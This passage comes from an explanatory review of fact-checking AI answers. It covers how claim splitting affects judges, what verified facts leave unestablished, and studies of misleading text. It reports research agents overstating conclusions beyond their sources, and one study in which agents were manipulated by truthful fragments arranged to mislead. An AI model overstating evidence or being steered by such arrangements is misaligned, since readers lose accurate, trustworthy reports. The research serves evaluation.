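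The choice of rule also affected MedSNIP's results. When Iqbal and colleagues called an answer false if any unit was false, snippets had a clear lead in 7 of 14 comparisons. When they required at least two false units, snippets led in 12.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined why splitting helps in some studies and hurts in others. They used three splitting methods and several judges, then averaged each judge's scores for the parts in a way that gives low scores extra weight. The table shows balanced accuracy, with chance at 50%:

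| Texts | Judge | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, two of the three methods helped AlignScore, the weaker judge, while all three hurt MiniCheck. FActScore's method, which produced the most claims, lowered MiniCheck's score by almost nine points. On the longer ChatGPT answers, moderate splitting helped MiniCheck slightly.

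Hu and colleagues describe a trade-off. Splitting a text into more claims makes each one easier to judge, but every extra claim adds another chance of a bad split, a failed search or a wrong verdict. For example, suppose a judge accepts 95% of true claims, and accepts a text only if it accepts every claim in it. If its mistakes are independent, it will accept an entirely true text 77% of the time if the text has five claims, but only 63% of the time if it has nine.

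The calculation may also explain why strong judges gain less from splitting. A judge that is right on 80% of true texts without splitting must be right on about 97.5% of individual claims to do as well when each text is split into nine. A judge that starts at 55% needs only about 93.6%. With false texts, splitting makes the judge's task easier, because more claims give it more chances to find the error.

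Some of the damage comes from splitting claims badly rather than from making them small. Hu and colleagues found that FActScore's method often broke up simple facts and produced repeated claims, while VeriScore's tended to leave out context. When they had a model check for and correct such errors, accuracy with FActScore's method on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to about 67%, slightly better than with no splitting.

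*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the judge of that name, tested whether splitting claims helps models check them against a given document. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialized checkers, and it multiplied the cost by two to four.

### Fitting the claim to the judge

If judges differ this much, a tool could adjust the size of the claims to suit its judge. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure size as

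atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim),

so a claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, and a claim with four has an atomicity of 2. They built larger claims by repeatedly merging pairs of atomic facts, then tested three small language models as judges. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, an older 7B Llama model about pairs, and a 3B model trained for fact-checking about groups of four.

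Lu and colleagues then trained a program to decide whether to split claims further, one claim at a time. Its reward is the change in the judge's confidence, where confidence is the gap between the probabilities the judge gives to "true" and "false". They chose confidence because newly split claims have no correct labels to learn from, and because confidence had tracked accuracy closely in their tests.

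On claims from PerplexityAI that contained two or four facts, the program raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over other splitting methods. On ChatGPT's claims, it raised the judge's confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, checked against retrieved evidence, the judge's confidence was highest with the program, but its verdicts were correct only 65.2% of the time, compared with 80.9% to 88.7% with the other methods.

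### How much evidence should a citation cover?

A related question is how much text a citation should point to. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models long documents divided into blocks of 1 to 32 sentences and had them cite blocks in their answers. For fairness, they compared only statements whose citations covered similar amounts of text.

Citing the smallest blocks never gave the best results, and blocks of four or eight sentences worked best in 12 of 16 comparisons. The best size also varied by task. When Llama-3.3-70B cited 16 to 31 sentences in total, four-sentence blocks worked best for questions that required linking facts from different places, and 16-sentence blocks worked best for summaries of government reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best size depends on how the evidence is spread out, since a summary draws on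 long continuous passages.

Their scoring somewhat favors larger blocks, because a block counts as relevant if any part of it is. They point out that scores on a separate measure, whether all the cited text together supports the statement, usually got worse at the largest size. This is good evidence against very large blocks, but the relevance scoring still favors medium blocks over single sentences. They also didn't measure how easily a person can check each kind of citation, though ease of checking is the usual reason for citing single sentences.

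### What explains the different results?

The strength of the judge explains part of the disagreement. GPT-5.4 benefited from larger units, and MiniCheck did best on Wikipedia claims when they weren't split, while weaker judges often needed smaller pieces. Lu and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern neatly, since their smallest judge did best with the largest claims. But that judge was trained specifically for fact-checking, and its four-fact claims combined facts that didn't necessarily depend on each other. MedSNIP's snippets were meant to keep dependent clauses together, so two units with the same number of facts can pose very different problems for a judge.

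*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helped only when each part came with its own matching evidence. Giving every part the same evidence added complexity without making the claim clearer, and sometimes lowered accuracy. MedSNIP's main comparison used no outside evidence, so it couldn't show any benefit from searching separately for each small claim. Iqbal and colleagues built a judge that searches the web and medical abstracts, but they didn't use it to compare atoms with snippets.

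In Tran and colleagues' tests, FActScore-style splitting raised accuracy by about 21 points on SciFact and lowered it by about 20 on CovidFact, with the same judge. Neither explanation accounts for these results. The mix of true and false claims or the rule for combining verdicts might explain the difference, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

### Choosing a size also changes the share

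Larger claims help a judge find errors, but using them also changes the score. MedSNIP's regrouping cut the number of units by 56%, and the share of true units in the same answers fell from 90–93.5% to 86.4%.

The checkable share of the Northby answer also changes. Under MedSNIP's patterns, claims 1 to 3 could form one snippet about ridership, claims 4 and 5 one about cost, claims 6 and 7 one about the fare, and claims 8 and 9 a recommendation with its reason. If everything in a snippet must be checkable, the share is 2 of 4, or 50%, compared with 67% for the atomic claims. But the cost is also a reason for calling the service a poor use of money, so another annotator could merge claims 4, 5, 8 and 9, which would lower the share to 1 of 3, or 33%.

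## What is left of an answer after all its parts are verified?

Every version of the Northby answer so far has advised the town to end its Saturday bus. Suppose we replace the last two sentences and keep the rest:

> Northby's Saturday bus carried 4,100 passengers in 2025, down from 5,000 in 2024. It cost the town $61,500 in 2025, or $15 a passenger. Ridership fell because the fare went up in January. The service is good value. The town should keep it.

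Claims 1 to 7 are the same as before. Town records still settle only the first six of the nine claims, so the checkable share is again 67%. The supported share doesn't change either. If a filter discards the cause, the opinion and the advice, as many filters do, both answers score 100%. But a council that followed the first answer would end the service, and one that followed the second would keep it.

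A score that depends only on the six verified claims will be the same for both answers, because both contain the same six. Those claims can't imply both that the town should end the service and that it should keep it, so at least one answer gives advice that its facts don't establish. Probably both do, since the passenger counts and accounts don't show whether $15 a passenger is too much.

### What counts as left over

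The part of an answer that its verified claims don't establish is its compositional residue. Let V be the verified claims, K the background knowledge that everyone involved accepts, and A everything the answer conveys, including what it implies without stating. Then

residue = everything in A that V and K together do not entail.

In the original Northby answer, V is claims 1 to 6 and K is ordinary knowledge such as arithmetic. The residue contains claims 7, 8 and 9, and also the unlisted point that the cost and the fall in ridership are reasons to end the service. The answer doesn't state this, but most readers will assume it when they see the figures followed by the advice.

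An item in the residue can still be true. The fare rise may well have driven passengers away, and ending the bus service may be wise. The residue also depends on what goes into K. If everyone on the council accepts that a bus costing more than $12 a passenger is a poor use of money, claim 8 follows from the accounts and is no longer in the residue. If only half of them accept that premise, it's hard to say whether the premise belongs in K.

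### Checks that run in one direction

Suppose a tool splits a text T into a list of claims. The split preserves the truth of T only if two conditions hold:

1. T entails each claim, so the tool has added nothing.
2. The claims together entail T, so the tool has lost nothing.

Researchers usually test the first condition, as Wanner and colleagues did with DecompScore. They test the second much less often. Coverage is the closest measure, but a tool can capture every fact in a text and still lose the connections between them. Splitting Northby's third sentence into "Ridership fell" and "The fare went up in January" meets the first condition but not the second, because both claims would be true even if people had stopped riding for some other reason.

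In *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 works published through August 2026 and found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth. The two conditions above are an obvious candidate, but someone would have to turn them into a test that a program can run on ordinary prose. Kekatos and colleagues suggest starting with natural logic, which reasons over sentences without translating them into formulas, and then testing existing tools against the result. They built their collection by following citations from a starting set, so a criterion may exist in work they didn't find.

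They found a similar gap in whole systems. Some papers offer a guarantee for one component, such as a detector or a chain of reasoning, but none combines such guarantees into one that covers the final verdict the reader sees.

The same problem can arise inside a single claim. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) studied systems that divide a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, then look for evidence for each part. Suppose one document shows that Northby ran a Saturday bus in 2025, and another shows that the town once spent $61,500 on a bus. Together, they cover every part of the claim "Northby's Saturday bus cost the town $61,500 in 2025", even if the money bought a school bus in 2019.

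Dividing claims in this way lowered the accuracy of one model, Gemma2-9B, from 88.7% to 61.1% on claims from Wikipedia. When Dey and Collomosse added a step that compared the evidence with the full claim, accuracy rose to 78.7%. They also used an automatic entailment model to measure how often the evidence cited for a "supported" verdict entailed the claim. On one dataset, Llama3.1-8B gave the right verdict 67.4% of the time without dividing claims, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts had evidence that entailed the claim. Dividing the claims raised the share with such evidence to 72.5% but lowered accuracy to 51.4%.

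### Causes and sequences

Two true claims can become a false statement when a writer joins them with "because". *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Mars rotates more slowly than Earth because it has less mass". Mars has less mass and rotates slightly more slowly, but a planet's mass doesn't directly determine how fast it spins. A tool that splits the sentence into its two facts will mark both as true.

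Xie and colleagues tested three systems on 50 texts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, all chosen because they involved a logical link. VeriScore missed the link in 78% of them, SAFE in 60% and Factcheck-GPT in 48%. The sample is small, so the ranking of the three is less certain than the finding that all of them miss many links. The figures also don't measure how often ordinary answers contain a false link.

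A writer can suggest a cause without using "because". In an example that Bianchi (2013) discusses in *Implicating*, someone reports that Tom ate the shrimp and got food poisoning. Most people will assume that the shrimp made him ill. The philosopher H. P. Grice argued that this isn't part of what "and" means, only an implicature. Grice treated the order of events in the same way, so the sentence would be literally true even if Tom had fallen ill first and eaten the shrimp a week later. (MontageLie, a benchmark in the next section, uses true statements to tell misleading stories.)

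A writer can easily raise the checkable share by implying a cause instead of stating it. If Northby's third sentence read "The fare went up in January, and ridership fell", it would contain no causal claim for a tool to extract, and the share would rise to 6 of 8, or 75%. Most readers would still conclude that the fare rise caused the drop in ridership.

### From some cases to all

Many misleading health claims draw unsupported conclusions from a real finding. *Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) examines the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, which relied on a study reporting that chloroquine reduced infection by a coronavirus. The study included no human experiments and concerned SARS-CoV-1, a different virus from the one that causes COVID-19. A checker could verify the finding without noticing either problem.

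Glockner and colleagues describe such cases formally. Let P be the accurate premises and c the false claim. P doesn't support c, but adding a set of false premises, F, closes the gap:

P does not support c, but P and F together do.

In this example, F includes the assumption that whatever works outside the human body works in patients. The researchers reconstructed 184 real arguments from articles by Health Feedback, an organization that reviews health claims with scientists. They found 435 gaps that needed a false premise, or about 2.4 per argument. In the 70 arguments that all three trained annotators completed, each found an average of 72.5% of the gaps on the final list.

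A strict definition of the residue would include good generalizations along with bad ones. Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) examines kinds of conclusion that never follow from certain kinds of premise, such as general statements from particular cases. Pigden's (2025) review of the book illustrates this barrier with the Cambridge spies, a group of British agents who worked for the Soviet Union. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" stays true however many other spies we consider. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" may be true of those two, but it becomes false once we include Blunt, who didn't flee.

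Another barrier is that facts about the past don't entail claims about the future. Two years of passenger counts can't entail that Northby's ridership will fall again next year, and adding more years of counts wouldn't change that.

By this standard, the residue contains almost every scientific claim about unobserved cases. Glockner and colleagues therefore accept strong inductive support in place of entailment. This is sensible, but it replaces a yes-or-no question with one of degree. If ridership fell after fare rises in each of fifty similar towns, that would be good evidence that fare rises reduce ridership, while two years of figures from one town would be poor evidence. A list that marks every observation as "supported" doesn't show how strongly the observations support the conclusion.

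### Emphasis, order and omission

Grice's best-known example of an implicature is a letter of reference for a student who wants a philosophy job. The writer says that the student's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly, and nothing else. A checker could confirm both statements, but anyone who reads the letter will still conclude that the student is bad at philosophy.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Grice explained this by saying that we expect people in a conversation to be truthful, relevant and orderly, and to give as much information as the purpose requires. When a teacher leaves out the one thing the employer needs to know, the employer looks for a reason.

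An omission can change the meaning of every figure in an answer. Suppose roadworks stopped Northby's bus on ten Saturdays in 2025. The bus would then have carried about 98 passengers on each Saturday it ran, compared with about 96 the year before. The answer's passenger counts would still be correct, but its account of declining demand would be wrong. A checker who verifies the nine claims has no reason to look for roadworks.

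Small words can also change what an answer suggests. "Ridership fell, but the bus cost only $15 a passenger" sounds like a defense of the service, while "The bus cost only $15 a passenger, but ridership fell" sounds like a complaint, though both contain the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists "but", "even", "still" and "therefore" among the words whose meaning includes this kind of suggestion. A tool that splits these sentences will probably produce the same two claims from each and lose the difference.

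Omission was the most common fallacy that Glockner and colleagues recorded. In one case, people cited a study as evidence that the spike proteins produced by RNA vaccines can damage blood vessels, but ignored its conclusion that vaccination could protect against such damage. The count is probably too high, because annotators also used this category when no other fitted.

Kekatos and colleagues point out that even a split that preserves truth can lose what the text implies. In an example from Tran and colleagues, their tool takes a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921. It divides the sentence at "and", then replaces "He" with Einstein's name. The two resulting claims pass all of the tool's checks and together entail the original sentence. But a reader of the original could easily think that Einstein won the prize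 for relativity, when the committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect.

Checks based on formal logic can also miss misleading claims. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the premise is that tariffs on France will rise by 10%. It follows logically that tariffs on either France or some other European countries will rise by 10%, because an "or" statement is true if one part is. But people who hear this will think that other countries may face higher tariffs, which the premise gives them no reason to believe. Chan and colleagues argue that showing readers each logical step and letting them decide won't reliably prevent this, because many people won't read the steps or won't spot the problem if they do.

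It can be hard to say exactly what a text implies. Grice's reasoning explains why "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, since a speaker who knew that all athletes smoked would have said so. By the same reasoning, the sentence should also suggest that "several athletes smoke" is false, but people rarely mean that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such false predictions as a serious difficulty for Grice's theory.

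Implicature is harder to define for chatbots, because Grice defined it by what the speaker means, and people disagree about whether a language model means anything. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what readers would typically infer. That seems the better definition for checking AI answers, since the reader is the one who may be misled. But readers infer different things, so A, and therefore the residue, will always have some unclear edges.

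### Verdicts and advice

An overall verdict needs a standard, and the Northby answer doesn't give one. "Poor use of public money" could mean that the bus costs more than similar buses elsewhere, that the riders have other ways to travel, or that the town needs the money for something else. Verified figures can help the reader judge each of these claims, but the reader has to know which one the writer meant.

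Advice also needs a premise about what matters. The philosopher David Hume is the source of Hume's Law, or the is-ought gap, which holds that no statement about what ought to happen follows from statements of fact alone. To get from $15 a passenger to "The town should end it", the answer needs a premise like "The town should not spend more than $12 a passenger on a bus". Someone who thinks a town owes residents without cars a way to reach the shops could accept all six facts and reject that premise.

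Hume's Law is controversial, and the main objection comes from the logician Arthur Prior. It works with Northby as follows. From "The bus carried 4,100 passengers", we can validly infer this sentence:

> Either the bus carried 4,100 passengers or the town should end the service.

If that sentence counts as advice, we have derived advice from a fact. If it doesn't, we can use it as a factual premise and add another, that the bus did not carry 4,100 passengers. Together they imply that the town should end the service, so we have again derived advice from facts.

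Russell answers by keeping the facts fixed and changing which outcomes count as ideal. This can change the truth of a normative sentence but not a descriptive one. She proves that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if they guarantee that it is true whatever counts as ideal. Prior's first argument meets this condition. Once we know that the bus carried 4,100 passengers, the "either" sentence is true whether or not the town should end the service. His second argument fails for a different reason, because its premises, taken together, depend on what the town should do.

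The exception does more than define the counterexamples out of existence, because the conclusions it allows are useless as advice. We could replace "the town should end the service" with "the bus is a hedgehog", and Prior's first argument would be just as valid. Pigden made a similar point in his earlier defense of Hume's Law. According to Pigden, the book resolves technical problems in an earlier proof by Russell and Greg Restall, in *Barriers to Consequence* (2010).

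Another objection is that the facts of a situation settle what is right, so two situations with the same facts can't differ in what anyone should do. Pigden replies that even if this is true, it isn't a truth of logic. Someone could know all the facts about Northby, reason perfectly, and still need to know which moral principle connects those facts to a decision.

Advice such as "The town should end the service" may still be true or false rather than a matter of taste. Pigden notes that the same proof covers general statements and predictions, and predictions can be true. But a checker who has confirmed only the six facts hasn't shown whether the advice is true.

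### Many small doubts

Even an answer that offers no opinion or advice can be less reliable than its individual claims. If it contains twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Philosophers call a version of this the preface paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces it to a 1965 paper by D. C. Makinson, who quoted a mathematician's preface apologizing for any errors in his textbook. The mathematician had good reason to believe each statement in the book, but also to believe that at least one was wrong. A later reprint contained three pages of corrections. Some philosophers, following Henry Kyburg, conclude that it can be rational to believe each of many claims without believing that they are all true.

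This differs from the other kinds of residue because a list of claims does entail that everything on the list is true. The doubt comes from V, which in practice contains whatever a judge has accepted, including the judge's mistakes. The 36% also depends on the claims being independent. If they all come from one source and are right or wrong together, the figure could be as high as 95%.

How much this matters depends on which facts the answer's conclusion relies on. If Northby's recommendation relied on all six recorded facts, and each had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all six were correct would be about 74%. If the recommendation relied only on the cost, an error in the 2024 passenger count would not affect it.

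### Can the conclusion go on the list?

The residue is more than a set of claims that somebody forgot to write down, because listing the cause, the verdict and the advice doesn't ensure that a judge can check them. The Northby list has included all three from the start, and the two opposite answers still got the same score. Listing them does help, since a reader can then see that the answer contains a recommendation and that nobody has verified it.

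A tool could also list the inference as a claim, such as "If claims 1 to 6 are true, the town should end the service". If a judge accepted that claim and all six facts, the advice would follow. But to accept the inference, the judge would have to decide whether the facts are good enough reasons for the advice, which is the same question reworded.

Xie and colleagues built a system that checks links in this way. It identifies whether a sentence expresses a cause, a condition, a sequence or a contrast, then searches Google for evidence about the link. Five language models vote on whether the link holds. In the Mars example, the system gives the facts a score of 1 and the link a score of 0, and averages them to 0.5. This is better than the 1.0 that the facts alone would get, but still too high for a sentence whose main point is false.

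People can often agree about links like these. Two annotators agreed on about 92% of the links in a set of answers that Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o write. But most of those links were false by design, and the topics included astronomy, medicine and economics, where published research can settle many questions. A search is unlikely to find such research on why people stopped riding one town's bus.

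*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) takes a related approach. Its program looks for evidence that connects the same or similar events by the same relation. If a local newspaper had reported that the fare rise drove riders away, this method could accept claim 7. It would then rely on the reporter's judgment about the cause, which might be no better than the chatbot's.

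Chan and colleagues propose listing implied claims as well. A language model would list what readers are likely to infer from a statement, and a logical system would calculate what proportion of those inferences the evidence supports. The method should lower the score of the misleading sentence about tariffs. But it could also penalize good sentences because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people make many reasonable inferences that aren't logically valid. If someone says that the US Federal Reserve may raise interest rates, listeners can reasonably infer that it may not, but a strict logical system would lower the statement's score for that inference.

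Whether listing the missing premise helps depends on the premise:

| Statement | Missing premise | What remains once someone states the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The bus cost $15 a passenger | Divide the total cost by the number of passengers | A calculation |
| The town should end the service | The town should end any bus that costs it more than $12 a passenger | A comparison of two numbers, if everyone accepts the rule |
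| The fare rise caused the fall in ridership | Ridership would not have fallen without the fare rise | A premise as hard to check as the conclusion |
| Ridership will fall again next year | The trend will continue | A forecast that nobody can confirm yet |
| The service is a poor use of public money | The money would do more good elsewhere | A judgment about what the town should value |

Checking the first two rows becomes mechanical. Arithmetic is the clearest case, and software already checks it well. VeriFin, a system by Kekatos and colleagues, compares financial claims with companies' filed data and passes the calculation to a solver, a program that checks formulas. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

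A decision rule works in much the same way. If the council's minutes contain the $12 limit, a checker can confirm that the limit exists and that the bus exceeds it. This shows only that the rule requires the town to end the service. The advice follows if the town should obey its own rule, which most people on a council would accept. But they can't assume this if they are meeting to decide whether to change the limit.

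Even a mechanical check depends on someone turning the sentence into the right calculation. Kekatos and colleagues use the example claim that unemployment in Cyprus fell by 10% during 2025. Before checking it, someone has to choose the measure of unemployment, the start and end dates, and the version of the official data. They also have to decide what "10%" means, since a fall in the rate from 5% to 4.5% is 10% in relative terms but half a percentage point in absolute terms. A solver can correctly check the formula it receives and still prove a different claim from the one in the text if the sentence was translated badly.

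Northby's figure of $15 per passenger has the same weakness. The town's 4,100 "passengers" may be boardings, and about 80 people each boarding once every Saturday could account for all of them. The cost would still be $15 a boarding, but about $780 a year for each rider.

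## What have experiments found when the parts are true but the whole is not?

The clearest experiments use texts that researchers deliberately made misleading, so they know that every part is true and the whole is false. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took accurate summaries of stories and retold the same events in a misleading order. They named the benchmark MontageLie, after the film technique of rearranging scenes to change their meaning.

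In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it looks like the reason for the violence. Both events happen in the story, so a checker that looks them up one at a time will accept both.

### True events in a false order

MontageLie has 1,303 source texts (666 transcripts of television episodes and 637 literary texts), each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, listed the events in each summary in the order they happened. A program then shuffled the list, and the model rewrote the events one by one, with instructions to present each as happening after the ones before it. The new summary therefore gives a false order of events, unlike a flashback, which tells events out of order but still lets the reader work out what happened first.

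The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, which depend on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. For n events,

shuffle degree = (pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Ten events form 45 pairs. The "easy" texts are the most heavily shuffled, since a small change is harder to notice. Two people checked 200 of the false texts and found that, at every difficulty level, at least 96% had a different meaning from the original and at least 98% kept the original's events intact.

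The researchers scored each checking method by AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. If two true texts score 90 and 80 and two false ones score 85 and 60, the true text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 75%. A method that gives every text a score of 95 gets 50%, the same as guessing.

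| Level | Wrong pairs out of 45 | FActScore | AlignScore | GPT-4o-mini on the whole text | DoveScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36–40 | 50.9% | 56.5% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| Medium | 25–29 | 51.1% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| Hard | 14–18 | 50.2% | 56.8% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| Extreme | 3–6 | 49.7% | 56.3% | 58.6% | 57.9% |
| Average | | 50.5% | 56.6% | 64.2% | 65.3% |

FActScore, which checks atomic facts, did no better than chance at telling true texts from false ones. It gave high scores to both, as expected when they contain the same facts. GPT-4o-mini was the whole-text judge and also did the checking inside FActScore, so the 14-point gap between them comes from the method, not the model.

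AlignScore's small advantage may come from checking whole sentences, since a sentence can contain two events in the wrong order. But some of the advantage may come from wording. People wrote the original summaries and GPT-4o-mini wrote the false ones, and a measure that only counts the words a text shares with its source averaged 54.0%.

Even the whole-text judge was poor. At 64.2%, it preferred the false text in roughly one pair out of three.

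### Adding a check of the order

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues proposed as a remedy, separates facts about events from descriptive facts such as "Octopuses have three hearts", where order doesn't matter. It checks every fact against the source. It then puts the supported events in order twice, once as the source has them and once as the summary has them, and compares the two lists:

DoveScore = w × (share of events supported) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − w) × (share of descriptive facts supported),

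where w is the fraction of all the facts that are events.

A text with ten events and five descriptive facts, all true, scores 100% when only the facts count. If the order of events also counts, the text scores 44% when 38 of the 45 pairs of events are in the wrong order, and 94.1% when four are. A text with every event in the right order would score 93.3% if the checker wrongly rejected one event, so one checker error lowers the score more than four misordered pairs do. This probably explains why DoveScore did slightly worse than the whole-text judge at the extreme level.

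DoveScore scored 14.8 points higher than FActScore with the same model, but only one point higher than asking that model to judge the whole text. Its main advantage over that approach is that it can show which facts failed and whether the order was wrong. It would not help with the two Northby answers that give opposite advice, because they describe the same events in the same order.

The test used old models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and current models would probably judge whole texts better. A better model wouldn't fix FActScore, because splitting a text into separate facts discards their order before the judging model receives them. Later evidence also indicates that newer models have trouble with misleading sets of facts. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that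 12 of 14 models accepted unestablished rumors more than 65% of the time after reading truthful fragments arranged to mislead.

### Unsupported claims in research reports

The faults in ordinary AI answers aren't planted, so researchers have to find them first. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* for "deep research" reports, which AI agents write after searching many sources. PhD students wrote questions in their own specialties, and three systems wrote reports answering them. The students then judged selected sentences from the reports.

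The test set contains 621 claims from 15 reports. The researchers planted errors in 120 of them. Of the other 501, 27.0% (about 135) were unsupported, meaning the literature either contradicted them or didn't settle them.

One of the natural errors closely resembles the Northby recommendation. A report on scheduling construction projects described the strengths of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and concluded that they made the method "the most promising approach" for changing and uncertain conditions. The expert found recent reviews that recognized these strengths, but little research had compared the method directly with its rivals, so the conclusion went beyond the evidence.

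Annotators had to choose an error category for each unsupported claim, and Huang and colleagues list 22 kinds of error. These include blending results from different studies, dropping a necessary condition and generalizing from one small study, but also invented sources and wrong numbers, which checking each claim separately could catch. The paper illustrates several kinds but gives no counts, so faulty synthesis and over-generalization could account for a few of the 135 unsupported claims or for most of them.

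The 27.0% is higher than the error rate in a random sample of claims from these reports would be. To make sensible use of scarce expert time, the researchers deliberately chose more claims that were central to a report's argument and more that an automatic checker had already doubted. They also marked a whole sentence as unsupported if any part of it was.

Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers in the test set, including the 120 with planted errors. The experts, working alone, judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly. Rejecting all of them would have been right 84% of the time, so the experts must have accepted many of the planted errors. After three rounds of reviewing AI agents' verdicts, they judged 90.9% correctly.

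Tools that check separate claims did badly on the same test set. SAFE was right on 55.9% of the claims and VeriScore on 52.5%, while accepting every claim would have been right about 59% of the time. They failed mainly by rejecting supported claims, of which SAFE accepted 41% and VeriScore 37%. This is evidence that short search results are a poor basis for judging a research report, but it is little help in estimating how often these tools accept a bad conclusion.

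Medical answers have similar problems. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to support their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of cited claims, depending on the model. Quotations that gave no support at all were rare, so most failures were partial. The paper's failure types include turning "should" into "must" and applying advice for diabetic patients to everyone. In such cases the quotation is real and relevant, but the claim is stronger or broader.

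### Conclusions that go further than their sources

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring unsupported conclusions in natural text. In it, "smoothing" means drawing a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. For example, one report concluded that a method of generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than an approach built on Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. Two of the papers the report cited supported this, but one of them also included a test in which the Stable Diffusion model did better. Other evidence in the cited papers suggested that the conclusion held only under certain conditions.

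The researchers had seven AI systems write reports answering questions from four collections. A model picked out each report's main conclusions, usually about six or seven. For each conclusion, one agent searched the report's cited documents for support, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge compared the conclusion with the evidence from both agents and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially overstated.

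These are the results for the largest collection, with up to 65 reports from each system:

| System | Materially overstated (3–5) | Severely overstated (4–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

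Across all four collections, every system had a rate of at least 22%. The systems are recent and the researchers planted nothing in the reports, so this is good evidence that the problem is widespread in long research reports.

The exact percentages are less certain. The second agent's job was to find limits and counterevidence, and someone who looks hard enough can find a qualification for almost any conclusion. The percentages therefore depend on which omissions the judge considers important. The researchers also picked questions that required combining several documents, which give a system more chances to overstate than simple factual questions do.

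The figures are per conclusion, so they don't show how many reports contain an overstated one. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 443 conclusions in 65 reports, and about 128 of them were overstated, or nearly two per report. If each conclusion had the same independent chance of being overstated, about 90% of the reports would contain at least one overstated conclusion. If the overstated conclusions were concentrated in as few reports as possible, the share could be as low as about 30%.

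Singha Roy and colleagues also didn't limit their count to reports whose individual facts were all correct, so some of the overstated conclusions may come from reports that misquote their sources too. An ordinary fact-check would have raised doubts about those reports.

### Investment memos

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of natural errors. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos about 30 companies. Each memo covered one quarter and relied only on a set of official company documents. A program extracted 77,272 claims and checked them against the same documents.

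Depending on the agent, the documents contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of claims, but 36.94% to 41.11% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim because each memo contained about 50 to 60 claims. This is a real example of the problem of many small doubts described in the previous section.

The errors tended to cluster in the same memos. Codex, an OpenAI agent, averaged 63.2 claims per memo, and 1.77% of its claims were wrong. If the errors had been spread at random, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one, but only 36.94% did. The memos with errors had three on average, and 25 had six or more.

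The study didn't test whether the memos' conclusions followed from the facts. The prompt prohibited investment ratings and price targets, so the memos didn't recommend buying or selling. Each memo had to end with an overall assessment of "constructive", "mixed" or "cautious". But in the worked example, a memo about the retailer Home Depot, the program labeled the assessment "not applicable" because it was an interpretation, and left it out of the error count.

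That example shows why the assessment needed checking. The memo called Home Depot's quarter "constructive" and reported that sales had risen 14.1%. It also said the company hadn't disclosed its comparable sales growth, which the memo itself described as separating the underlying trend from effects such as acquisitions. In fact, Home Depot had reported comparable growth of 0.8%. The program caught the false statement, but nobody asked whether the quarter still looked "constructive" with that number included. It may have, since sales did grow, but the case for it is weaker.

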